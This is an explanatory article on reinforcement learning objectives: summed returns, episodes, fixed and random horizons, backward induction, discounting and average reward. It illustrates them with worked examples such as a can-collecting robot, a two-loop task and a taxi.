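# Expected return and episodes in reinforcement learning: what a summed reward assumes about the task and its time span

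## Rewards, returns and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for what follows. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, steer robots and write text. Training usually aims to make the total score per run as high as possible, on average across many runs. Each run is called an episode, and the average total score is called the expected return.

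Both terms fit chess easily because each game ends with a final result and the next starts from a fresh board. Many other tasks lack at least one of these features, and then the choice of what to add up, and over what period, affects which behaviour counts as best.

### States, actions and rewards

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) split the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. Time runs in steps, numbered from zero. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. One run produces a sequence $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \dots$, called a trajectory.

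One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go back to its base to recharge. Each can it collects earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat while the robot is searching, someone has to rescue it, and the reward is −3.

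Sutton and Barto treat anything that an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and battery belong to the environment. So does the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. They also advise designers to reward the result they want and leave the method open. If a designer rewards a chess program for taking pieces, the program may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

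The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state and reward. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This condition, the Markov property, requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects the future. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a raw sensor reading may not meet this requirement. For instance, one reading of a robot's position does not show its speed. Engineers therefore often add the velocity to the state or supply a short history of observations, though a short history does not guarantee the Markov property either.

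A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, given what it observes. We write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ selects action $a$ in state $s$. A policy can be fixed ("always search") or partly random, and the agent learns by changing it in response to experience.

### Returns and episodes

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. The robot that searches on a low battery may pick up cans now and need a rescue one step later. What the agent should maximise is therefore the return, meaning the rewards from a given moment onward, added up:

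$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Here $T$ is the final time step. The return $G_t$ leaves out rewards from before the decision at step $t$, since that decision cannot change them. If an agent receives rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and then the run stops, the return from the start is $G_0 = 3$, and the return after the first reward is $G_1 = 2$. Each return equals the next reward plus the return that follows it, $G_t = R_{t+1} + G_{t+1}$, with $G_T = 0$, and much of the theory relies on this identity.

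The $T$ in the formula is the time step at which an episode ends. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, such as a game or a trip through a maze, over which rewards are summed. The environment then resets to a starting state, which may be the same every time or drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Sutton and Barto add the condition that the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. For example, a chess program faces the same opening position whether it has just won or lost. Naik (2024), in the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, explains that the consequences of a decision therefore stay within the episode, as does credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

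Episodes of the same task can differ in length. A chess game may take thirty moves or a hundred, so $T$ is generally random and depends partly on how the agent plays. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. A designer can fix it in advance or let the episode run until the agent reaches a terminal state.

One can represent the end of an episode mathematically by treating the terminal state as absorbing, which means that it leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 followed by endless zeros add up to 3, just as the three rewards do alone. This convention allows one notation for tasks with and without an end, and it makes clear that events after the end add nothing to the return. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the convention to language models, where a special end-of-sequence action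 moves the process into an absorbing state with zero reward for the rest of the horizon.

Some tasks, called continuing tasks, have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Naik's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (2024), describes a Mars rover that hits a rock and damages a sensor. No reset repairs the sensor, so the rover has to make do with it on every later excursion. In a continuing task, the plain sum of rewards can be infinite, as it is when the reward is 1 at every step. Researchers commonly respond either by discounting, which shrinks each reward according to its delay, or by maximising the average reward per step.

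### Expected return

The same policy can produce different trajectories, because the environment is uncertain and the policy itself may be random. The standard objective averages over them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0] = \sum_{\tau} p_\pi(\tau)\, G_0(\tau)$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a trajectory and $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces it. (With continuous states or actions, an integral replaces the sum.) Lee writes out that probability as a product:

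$$p_\pi(\tau) = \Pr(S_0) \times \pi(A_0 \mid S_0) \times \Pr(S_1 \mid S_0, A_0) \times \pi(A_1 \mid S_1) \times \Pr(S_2 \mid S_1, A_1) \times \cdots$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product whose first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each step adds two more factors, the probability that the policy selects the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. Training can change only the policy's factors, and it raises expected return by making trajectories with a high return more likely.

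In a simplified version of the can-collecting robot example, the robot starts with a low battery and makes at most two decisions per run. Each search succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot then finds two cans and its battery stays low. Otherwise the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued, which ends the run. A policy that always searches can produce three trajectories.

| What happens | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
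|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches succeed | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2.56 |
| One search succeeds, then the battery runs flat | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −0.16 |
| The battery runs flat at once | 0.2 | −3 | −0.60 |

The last column sums to the expected return, 1.8, which no single run yields. If waiting brings in exactly one can per step, a policy that always waits has a return of 2 on every run. It therefore ranks above searching, even though searching brings in four cans on almost two runs out of three. If the chance of a successful search rises to 0.9, the expected return from searching becomes 2.85 and searching ranks higher.

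$J$ gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. Naik and colleagues regard the sum of rewards over an episode as the natural objective for episodic tasks, and they see no difficulty in defining the best policy for such tasks.

The expected return from the middle of a run is often useful too. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. A terminal state always has value zero. For the searching robot with one decision left, the value of a low battery is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. With two decisions left, it is 0.8 × (2 + 1) − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. This matches the table but takes fewer steps, because it adds the next reward to the value of the state that follows. The battery is low in both cases, so the values differ only because of the time remaining. Lee notes the same effect for finite tasks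 in general.

### What the objective assumes

Sutton and Barto put a large claim behind this apparatus, the reward hypothesis, which goes back to Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. On this view a designer who can state a goal at all can find some reward whose expected sum captures it. Whether that is so depends on what one assumes about goals and preferences. The objective $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$, for its part, carries four assumptions about the task:

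- The task ends, so that every run reaches a final step $T$ and the sum has a last term.
- Nothing after the end counts, whether it happens in the world outside or in a later episode.
- Rewards at different times add, so that a gain of 2 late in the run exactly makes up for a loss of 2 at the start.
- Good and bad runs may be averaged, so that a policy returning 4 half the time and 0 otherwise ranks level with one that always returns 2.

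A task can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a cleaning robot's shift ends every evening, but a scratch it leaves on the floor is still there the next morning. If each shift is an episode and the reward covers only that day's cleaning, the robot loses no reward for the scratch after the shift ends.

### The two-choice example

Naik and colleagues use a very small continuing MDP to show how much can depend on the treatment of time. The agent has a choice only in state 0, where it picks left or right. Left brings a reward of 1 at once, and right brings a reward of 2 after five steps. Every other state offers a single action, and these actions lead the agent back to state 0, where it chooses again.

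Both loops take five steps, and this matters as much as the rewards. If the left loop took only one step, an agent could go round it five times and collect 5 in the time it took to collect 2 from the right loop. A figure in Naik's thesis, which reuses the task under the name "Two Loop", supports the five-step length. It shows that a policy that picks left and right with equal probability earns 0.3 per step in the long run. One loop of each kind earns 3 in total, so the two together take 3 / 0.3 = 10 steps. The rewards over a single loop are therefore as follows.

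| Choice in state 0 | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $R_4$ | $R_5$ | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The loops are deterministic. If the agent always goes left or always goes right, every run of that policy from state 0 is the same, so averaging over runs does not affect the comparison. The comparison then depends only on how the designer treats time. The task has no terminal state, so the return $G_0$ has no last term unless the designer sets one. The designer can stop the run after a chosen number of steps and sum the rewards, or let it continue and either discount later rewards or measure the average reward per step. These objectives do not all favour the same choice in state 0, even though the states, actions and rewards are identical.

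## Tasks that end: adding up reward until a final step

The simplest way to compare left and right in the two-choice example is to stop the run after a fixed number of steps and add up the rewards. Many tasks end on their own, so the designer does not have to choose a stopping point. A chess game ends in a win or a draw, a delivery trip ends at the customer's door, and a robot arm fitting a single part finishes when the part is in place. The sum of rewards over such a run is finite even without a discount factor.

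### The case for the plain sum

One argument for the plain sum is that it can measure a real quantity. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that engineers who plan robot motions usually minimise a total cost in time or energy and stop counting when the robot reaches its goal. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) They want reinforcement learning to do the same. They think a discount factor has little meaning in engineering and can change which behaviour is best.

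Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The robot starts at 0 and moves one position left or right per step, except that moving left from 0 leaves it there. A step from position $x$ carries a penalty of $x + 1$, so the penalties grow as the robot nears the goal. Going straight there gives a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 adds a penalty of 1 per step forever, so the total is infinite and the robot should go to the goal.

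Now suppose the designer multiplies each cost by 0.9 for every step of delay. Staying at 0 then costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while going to the goal costs about 11.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A discount factor of 0.95 reverses the result (20 for staying, about 13.1 for going), and Georgiev and colleagues accept that a careful choice of discount factor can avoid the problem. With the plain sum, the designer doesn't have to make that choice.

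The expected sum of rewards also ranks policies when neither is better from every starting state. Suppose a maze has two entrances and the reward is −1 per step. Policy A needs 10 steps from the north entrance and 40 from the south, while policy B needs 20 and 15. If 70% of episodes start in the north, A takes 19 steps on average and B takes 18.5, so B ranks higher. At 80%, A takes 16 and B takes 19, so A ranks higher.

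An agent that can store a separate action for every state could combine A's northern route with B's southern one. Naik and colleagues consider agents that cannot, because the task has too many states for a table and the agent must use a compact approximation. Such an agent needs an objective that ranks every policy it can represent. For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues reject the weighting by starting states because the agent may never see those states again. That objection does not apply to episodic tasks, where every reset returns the agent to a starting state.

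### Deadlines and goals

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) treats tasks with a fixed horizon separately from tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state. A quiz with ten questions has a fixed horizon because the answers don't change its length. A trip through a maze lasts until the agent finds the exit.

Under a fixed horizon, every policy collects the same number of rewards, and only their size varies. If the agent can bring about the end, its choices also affect how many rewards it collects. Designers often combine the two kinds of ending. In experiments with grid mazes, Georgiev and colleagues end an episode when the robot reaches the goal or after 3,000 steps, well above the length of any best path.

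### Working backwards from the deadline

If the horizon is fixed and the designer knows the probabilities in the MDP, they can find the best policy directly by backward induction. The method goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s.

The calculation starts at the end. With one step left, nothing follows the current action, so the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. With two steps left, each action brings an immediate reward and leads to a state with one step left. The first calculation has already given the value of that state, so the designer only has to add the two numbers and pick the action with the highest total. The same operation then covers three steps left, four steps left and so on. If $v_k(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, then

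$$v_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + v_{k-1}(s')\bigr], \qquad v_0(s) = 0$$

where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$.

Backward induction works because of what Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the state it led to. The designer can therefore discard an inferior continuation permanently. In a task with ten states, two actions and twenty steps, there are 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, ways to assign an action to every state at every step. Backward induction evaluates only 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 combinations of step, state and action.

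When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, its best action depends on how many decisions remain. With one left, searching and waiting both have an expected return of 1, so the robot may do either. With two left, waiting has an expected return of 2 and searching only the 1.8 calculated earlier, so the robot should wait. If the battery goes flat on the first decision, the robot also loses its second, whereas no decision follows the last one.

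In general, the best policy for a task with a deadline depends on both the state and the time left. Farahmand represents it as a sequence of policies, one for each step. An agent that cannot tell which step it is on may be unable to follow such a sequence.

Most reinforcement learning agents do not know the probabilities, so they cannot do this calculation directly. According to Georgiev and colleagues, most of the field's algorithms still perform essentially the same updates, one state and action at a time, as the agent comes across them.

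### The two-choice example with a deadline

In the two-choice example, backward induction shows that the best choice in state 0 depends on how many steps are left. If fewer than five are left, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives nothing before the deadline, so left is better. If five or more are left, going right gives 2 and going left still gives 1. Both loops then return the agent to state 0 with five fewer steps left, so right is better by exactly 1.

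| Steps left in state 0 | Left, then the best choices | Right, then the best choices | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Right |
| 6 to 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Right |
| 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Right |

In an episode of seven steps, the agent should therefore go right first. It receives 2 on the fifth step and is back in state 0 with two steps remaining. It then goes left and receives 1, for a return of 3. An agent that always goes right gets only 2, because its second reward would arrive on step ten. An agent that always goes left also gets 2, with a reward of 1 on the first step and another on the sixth.

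Choosing at random does not help either. If the agent goes right with probability $q$ whenever it is in state 0, the first loop yields $1 + q$ on average and the second yields $1 - q$ before time runs out, so the expected return is 2 for every value of $q$. To get 3, the agent has to distinguish its second visit to state 0 from its first.

But the advantage of knowing the time does not grow with the horizon. Over 102 steps, the best policy collects 41, always going right collects 40, and always going left collects 21. The time-dependent policy never gains more than one extra reward of 1, in the last few steps. Its return per step approaches 0.4 as the horizon grows. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports the same long-run rate for always going right in the endless version of the task.

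### Why the end is worth zero

The calculation above starts from $v_0(s) = 0$ because the agent can collect no more reward once time is up. In tasks that the agent itself can end, the absorbing state has the same effect. Sutton and Barto note that a single terminal state is enough even for a game that can be won or lost. Winning and losing give different rewards on the transition into that state, and no further reward follows either outcome.

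Stopping has a value of zero, on the same scale as the value of continuing. The agent therefore does better to end the episode if the expected return from continuing is negative, and to keep it going if that return is positive. This means the designer's choice of rewards determines whether the agent should seek or avoid the end of the episode.

Sutton and Barto's examples include a task the agent should finish quickly and one it should keep going as long as possible. In golf, each stroke has a reward of −1 and the ball in the hole has a value of zero. The best return from the tee in their example is −3, for two drives and a putt, and each extra stroke lowers it by 1. In pole balancing, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and an episode ends when the pole falls too far or the cart runs off the track. If the reward is +1 for every step without a failure, ending the episode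 is the worst outcome, because every later reward is 0 instead of 1.

One of their exercises describes a designer who gets this wrong. A robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and its objective is the sum of these rewards. After training for a while, the robot shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective doesn't reward escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would give faster escapes a higher return. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent affects the episode's length.

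### Tasks that may never end

In pole balancing, every policy that never drops the pole has an infinite return, so these policies cannot be ranked by return. If rewards can be positive or negative, the total may not exist. For example, if the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) allows both positive and negative rewards when summing up to a fixed step, but requires rewards of zero or more when there is no final step, so that the sum is always well defined.

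Another solution, used in the theory of stochastic shortest path problems, is to make assumptions about which policies reach the end. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, start from the task of finding the lowest-cost route through a network to a destination. In their version, the choice at each junction fixes only the probabilities of where the next step leads, and the aim is to minimise the expected total cost. Individual steps may have positive or negative costs. *An Analysis of Transient Markov Decision Processes* traces the idea back to the "pursuit problems" of Eaton and Zadeh, in which all costs were positive.

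Such a task can end without a deadline. Suppose a robot tries to open a door as many times as it needs to, receiving a reward of −1 for each attempt and succeeding with probability 0.8 each time. After a failure the robot faces the same situation as before, so its expected return $v$ satisfies $v = -1 + 0.2v$, which gives $v = -1.25$. The robot also doesn't need a clock, because the number of failed attempts so far doesn't affect what it should do next.

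This only works if the robot actually keeps trying. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, call a policy proper if it ends with probability one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state the two usual assumptions:

- At least one policy is proper.
- Every policy that is not proper has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

If the route does not depend on chance, the first assumption means that some path leads from every junction to the destination, and the second means that every loop has a positive total cost. Together they guarantee that the best expected costs are the only solution of Bellman's equation, which is the recursion above without the count of steps left. They also guarantee that value iteration finds these costs from any initial guess, by repeating the backward step until the numbers stop changing.

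To see why the second assumption is necessary, suppose that a robot can leave a room at a cost of 1 or wait at no cost. Waiting forever has the lowest total cost, so the task never ends under the optimal policy. The equation $c = \min(1, 0 + c)$ also has no unique solution, because every number up to 1 satisfies it. If waiting costs 0.01 per step, the equation becomes $c = \min(1, 0.01 + c)$. Its only solution is $c = 1$, and the robot should leave at once.

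Bertsekas and Yu studied problems in which an agent can repeat a cycle of states at zero or negative cost. An improper policy may then be optimal, value iteration may fail to find the optimal costs, and those costs may not satisfy Bellman's equation. Anyone who uses the plain sum without a deadline therefore has to check that delay adds to the total cost.

### When a distant deadline stops mattering

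A fixed deadline avoids these difficulties, but it makes the best action depend on the time left. This dependence may matter little when the deadline is far away. In the two-choice example, the same first action is best for every horizon of five steps or more, so an agent with a thousand steps left can ignore the exact number of steps for now.

Results of this kind are called turnpike theorems, after the American toll roads, because it usually makes sense to start a long drive by joining the turnpike, whatever the exact destination. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved such a theorem for discounted rewards. If the horizon is long enough, an optimal first decision is also optimal with no deadline, and Shapiro gave an upper limit on how long the horizon needs to be. Discounting makes this plausible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of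 1 a hundred steps away is worth less than 0.00003 today, so the rewards that a deadline cuts off beyond that point can rarely change the best first decision.

The theorem is useful when the length of a task is uncertain. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996) deals with tasks whose horizon is drawn from a probability distribution. If the distribution has no upper limit, backward induction has no last step to start from. The paper instead calculates a turnpike horizon and solves the task for that many steps. It then uses the result in a rolling plan, where the agent carries out the first decision and plans again from the state it reaches.

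However, the required horizon can be very long. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that the shortest sufficient horizon is finite for any fixed discount factor, but that in almost all finite MDPs it grows without bound as the discount factor approaches certain values. This is probably because two first decisions can be almost equally good in the long run, in which case even a slight effect of the deadline determines which one is chosen. A small error in the estimated discount factor can then make a planning horizon far too short.

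Without discounting, no single horizon is long enough for every task. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves this with a process that leaves and returns to its starting state at rates the agent cannot affect. At each step, one policy's expected reward equals the probability that the process is in the starting state, and another policy's equals the probability that it is not. If the process leaves with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability 0.001, the first policy has the higher total for about 170 steps, but in the long run it averages 0.09 per step while the other averages 0.91. Lower probabilities can delay the crossover by any number of steps.

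Naik and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently long horizon exists for any MDP, but it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance. A designer who sets a long deadline and hopes it will make no difference is therefore relying on knowledge of the task.

### What the sum leaves out

When the agent in the two-choice example has four steps left, it goes left for a reward of 1 and gives up a reward of 2 that would have arrived one step after the deadline. This is the right decision if the task ends at the deadline, but if the run would have continued, the agent has lost half the reward it could have had from that loop.

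The best way to do a task that ends may change if the agent has to repeat it. Georgiev and colleagues compare a robot that travels to a goal once with one that receives a bonus at each arrival, returns to the start and repeats the trip forever. The first robot should minimise its cost per trip and the second its average cost per step, with the bonus counted as a negative cost. Suppose a slow route takes ten steps and costs 5, a quick route takes five steps and costs 10, and the bonus is 20. For a single trip, the slow route is better because it costs less and the bonus is the same either way. Over endless trips, the quick route is better because it earns a net 10 every five steps, or 2 per step, while the slow route earns a net 15 every ten steps, or 1.5 per step.

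Georgiev and colleagues show that the two versions have the same best policy only if the bonus is within a certain range. If it is too large, a short route with large penalties can score best, as here. If it is too small, the robot may do better to circle where penalties are small and never visit the goal. The sum over one trip misses this because it has no term for when the next trip can begin.

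The sum also excludes other effects after the final step, like the cleaning robot's scratch on the floor, unless the designer subtracts reward for them before the episode ends, for instance with a penalty for damage.

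## Tasks without an end: discounting rewards or averaging them

A robot that repeats a profitable trip forever collects an infinite total reward whichever route it takes, so the total can't be used to compare routes. The same problem arises in the endless version of the two-choice example. Always going left earns 1 every five steps and always going right earns 2, but both totals grow without limit. The two usual ways to compare such policies are to discount the rewards or average them.

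### Discounting

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the return becomes

$$G_t = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,n-1} R_{t+n}$$

The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later and about 3.5 if it arrives ten steps later. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

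If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the return cannot exceed $r_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A reward of 1 at every step therefore gives a return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Each return is still the next reward plus the return that follows, but the later return is now multiplied by $\gamma$. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, the first reward is 2, every later reward is 7 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The return from the second reward onward is 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70, so the return from the start is 2 + 0.9 × 70 = 65.

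Discounting makes the mathematics much easier. Without a deadline, the plain sum needed assumptions about which policies reach the end and how much reward each loop yields. Discounting needs none of them, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge from any initial guess in any finite MDP. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ this takes 459 rounds. Discounting can also reduce the random variation in the estimates from which an agent learns, but it introduces a systematic error.

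In some tasks, the discount factor describes something real. The usual example is money, because money received today can earn interest. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% per step. In other tasks, the designer adds a discount factor only to keep the sum of rewards finite, which Dewanto and Gallagher call artificial discounting.

An artificial discount factor can imply a preference that nobody holds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) considers a program that sets a firm's price every half hour. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the program would multiply a profit one year away by about 10<sup>−77</sup>. No firm treats next year's profits as practically worthless, so Frick trained the pricing programs to maximise average profit instead.

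### A discount factor as a chance of stopping

We can also read the discount factor as the probability that a run continues after each step, which connects continuing tasks to episodes. Suppose the run stops with probability $1 - \gamma$ after every step, whatever the agent does. The agent always receives the first reward, but it receives the second with probability $\gamma$, the third with probability $\gamma^2$, and so on. The expected undiscounted sum of the rewards then equals the discounted return.

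At $\gamma = 0.99$, the run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and lasts 100 steps on average. About half of all runs stop within 69 steps, while a few last several hundred. Because the chance of stopping never changes, the expected number of remaining steps is 100 however long the run has lasted. The agent therefore has no reason to change its behaviour as time passes, unlike an agent with a fixed deadline.

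This reading is accurate when something external stops the agent, such as someone switching a robot off at an unpredictable moment. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate if the agent's state or actions affect the chance of stopping. For example, the can-collecting robot is more likely to break down when it searches on a low battery, and a constant discount factor doesn't represent that risk.

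A stopped run can also start again. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, use a process that returns to its starting state with probability $1 - \gamma$ at each step and otherwise continues as before. The resets divide its history into independent cycles with an average length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The expected total reward in a cycle equals the discounted return $v_\gamma$ of the original task. A standard result in probability, the renewal–reward theorem, states that the long-run average is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle:

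$$\text{average reward with random restarts} = \frac{v_\gamma}{1/(1-\gamma)} = (1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma$$

Pla and colleagues had shown that a certain planning problem is computationally hard with discounted rewards, and they used this equation to extend the result to average rewards. The equation also means that a designer who discounts rewards in a continuing task is choosing the policy that would be best if the task restarted at random.

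The two-choice example shows the effect of the restarts. Going left earns a reward of 1 on the first step, while going right earns 2 on the fifth, which is discounted to $2\gamma^4$. Both loops return the agent to state 0 after five steps, so going right is better if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.84. The table gives each policy's discounted value from state 0, followed by the average reward it would earn with random restarts in state 0.

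| $\gamma$ | Value of left | Value of right | Left with restarts | Right with restarts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | 0.297 | 0.244 | Left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 0.244 | 0.320 | Right |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 | 0.204 | 0.392 | Right |
| No restarts | – | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | Right |

A restart can keep the agent from reaching the right loop's reward, but never the left loop's. It also returns the agent early to state 0, where going left gives another reward immediately. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the process restarts every five steps on average, which is frequent enough to make left the better choice. If the real task has no such restarts, the advantage of going left comes entirely from the discount factor. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example in which the preferred loop changes at a discount factor of about 0.80.

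### Episodes written as discounts

A discount factor need not be the same everywhere. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, attaches a separate one, $\gamma(s, a, s')$, to each move from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a next state $s'$. The return then satisfies

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})\,G_{t+1}$$

Ordinary discounting gives every move the same discount factor below 1. A move with a discount factor of zero ends an episode, because nothing that happens after it enters the return.

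White's first example has three states in a row and a reward of −1 per step. The episode ends when the agent moves right from the third state. In the usual description, the agent then stays in an absorbing state, and the designer must add a step to take it back to the start. White lets the last move lead directly to the first state and gives that move a discount factor of zero. The return is the same, but the agent's interaction with its environment continues without a break. The designer can therefore change where an episode ends without changing the description of the environment.

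The designer has to attach the zero to the move. Attaching it to arrival in the first state would also let the agent end the episode by moving left from the second state, avoiding its remaining penalties without finishing the task.

White demonstrates a similar failure with a simulated taxi that must take a passenger from one platform to another. Each step gives a reward of -1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off. Turns carry a slightly larger penalty, especially with the passenger on board. White divided the trip into two parts at the pickup and compared several ways of discounting at that point.

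| Discount factor | What the taxi did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for the pickup itself | Took the cheapest approach to the passenger, then needed more turns with the passenger on board | −8 |
| 0.1 for the pickup itself | Approached from a direction that saved turns later | −7.7 |
| 0 for being at the platform with the passenger | Kept leaving the platform and coming back, and never delivered the passenger | – |

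With a discount factor of zero for the pickup, penalties from the second part of the trip do not affect the first. A discount factor of 0.1 carries over enough of those penalties to improve the approach. In the last row, coming back to the platform always removes all later penalties from the return, so driving in circles gives a higher return than making the delivery.

White's notation puts an ordinary step, a partial break and the end of an episode on one scale from 1 to 0. The right number for a given move depends on whether the consequences beyond that move matter to the person who set the task, which the notation does not specify.

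### Average reward per step

The average-reward objective has no discount factor. It measures a policy by the reward it earns per step in the long run:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t]$$

In the two-choice example, always going left earns an average of 1/5 = 0.2 per step and always going right earns 2/5 = 0.4. Right is better by this measure, and the designer does not have to choose a discount factor.

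The average depends on how much time the agent spends in each state. Under a fixed policy, these shares usually settle down to constant values called the stationary distribution, $d_\pi(s)$. Multiplying each state's share by the expected reward per step in that state and adding the results gives the average reward:

$$r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

Suppose the can-collecting robot operates forever. When its battery is high, it always searches, which brings in two cans per step and leaves the battery low with probability 0.1. When its battery is low, a search still brings in two cans with probability 0.8, but otherwise the robot must be rescued, which gives a reward of −3 and recharges the battery. Instead of searching on a low battery, the robot can wait and collect one can per step, or spend a step recharging and collect nothing.

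If the robot also searches when its battery is low, the battery is high for some share $h$ of the time. In the long run, the battery must go from high to low as often as from low to high, so $0.1h = 0.2(1-h)$ and $h = 2/3$. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Choice on a low battery | Time with a high battery | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2/3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.67 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
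| Recharge | 10/11 | 10/11 × 2 = 1.82 |

Recharging is best because the robot gives up one step's reward for a high battery that lasts ten steps on average. Just before a deadline, recharging would be the worst choice because the robot would have no time left to use the charge.

Averaging has no built-in time scale, which is especially useful when an agent has to explore. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) wanted an agent to visit all parts of an environment as evenly as possible. They maximised an average because, they argue, discounting limits the agent's planning to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the agent should also visit states that take longer to reach.

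The average can also be independent of where the agent starts. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) points out that the discounted objective depends on the starting states. However, the best average reward is the same from every state only under certain conditions. Researchers often assume that the task is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The Mars rover with the damaged sensor violates this assumption because no policy repairs the sensor. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* notes that a learning algorithm could still do as well as possible in whatever part of such a task it ended up, but that defining an optimal policy becomes complicated.

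### What the average leaves out

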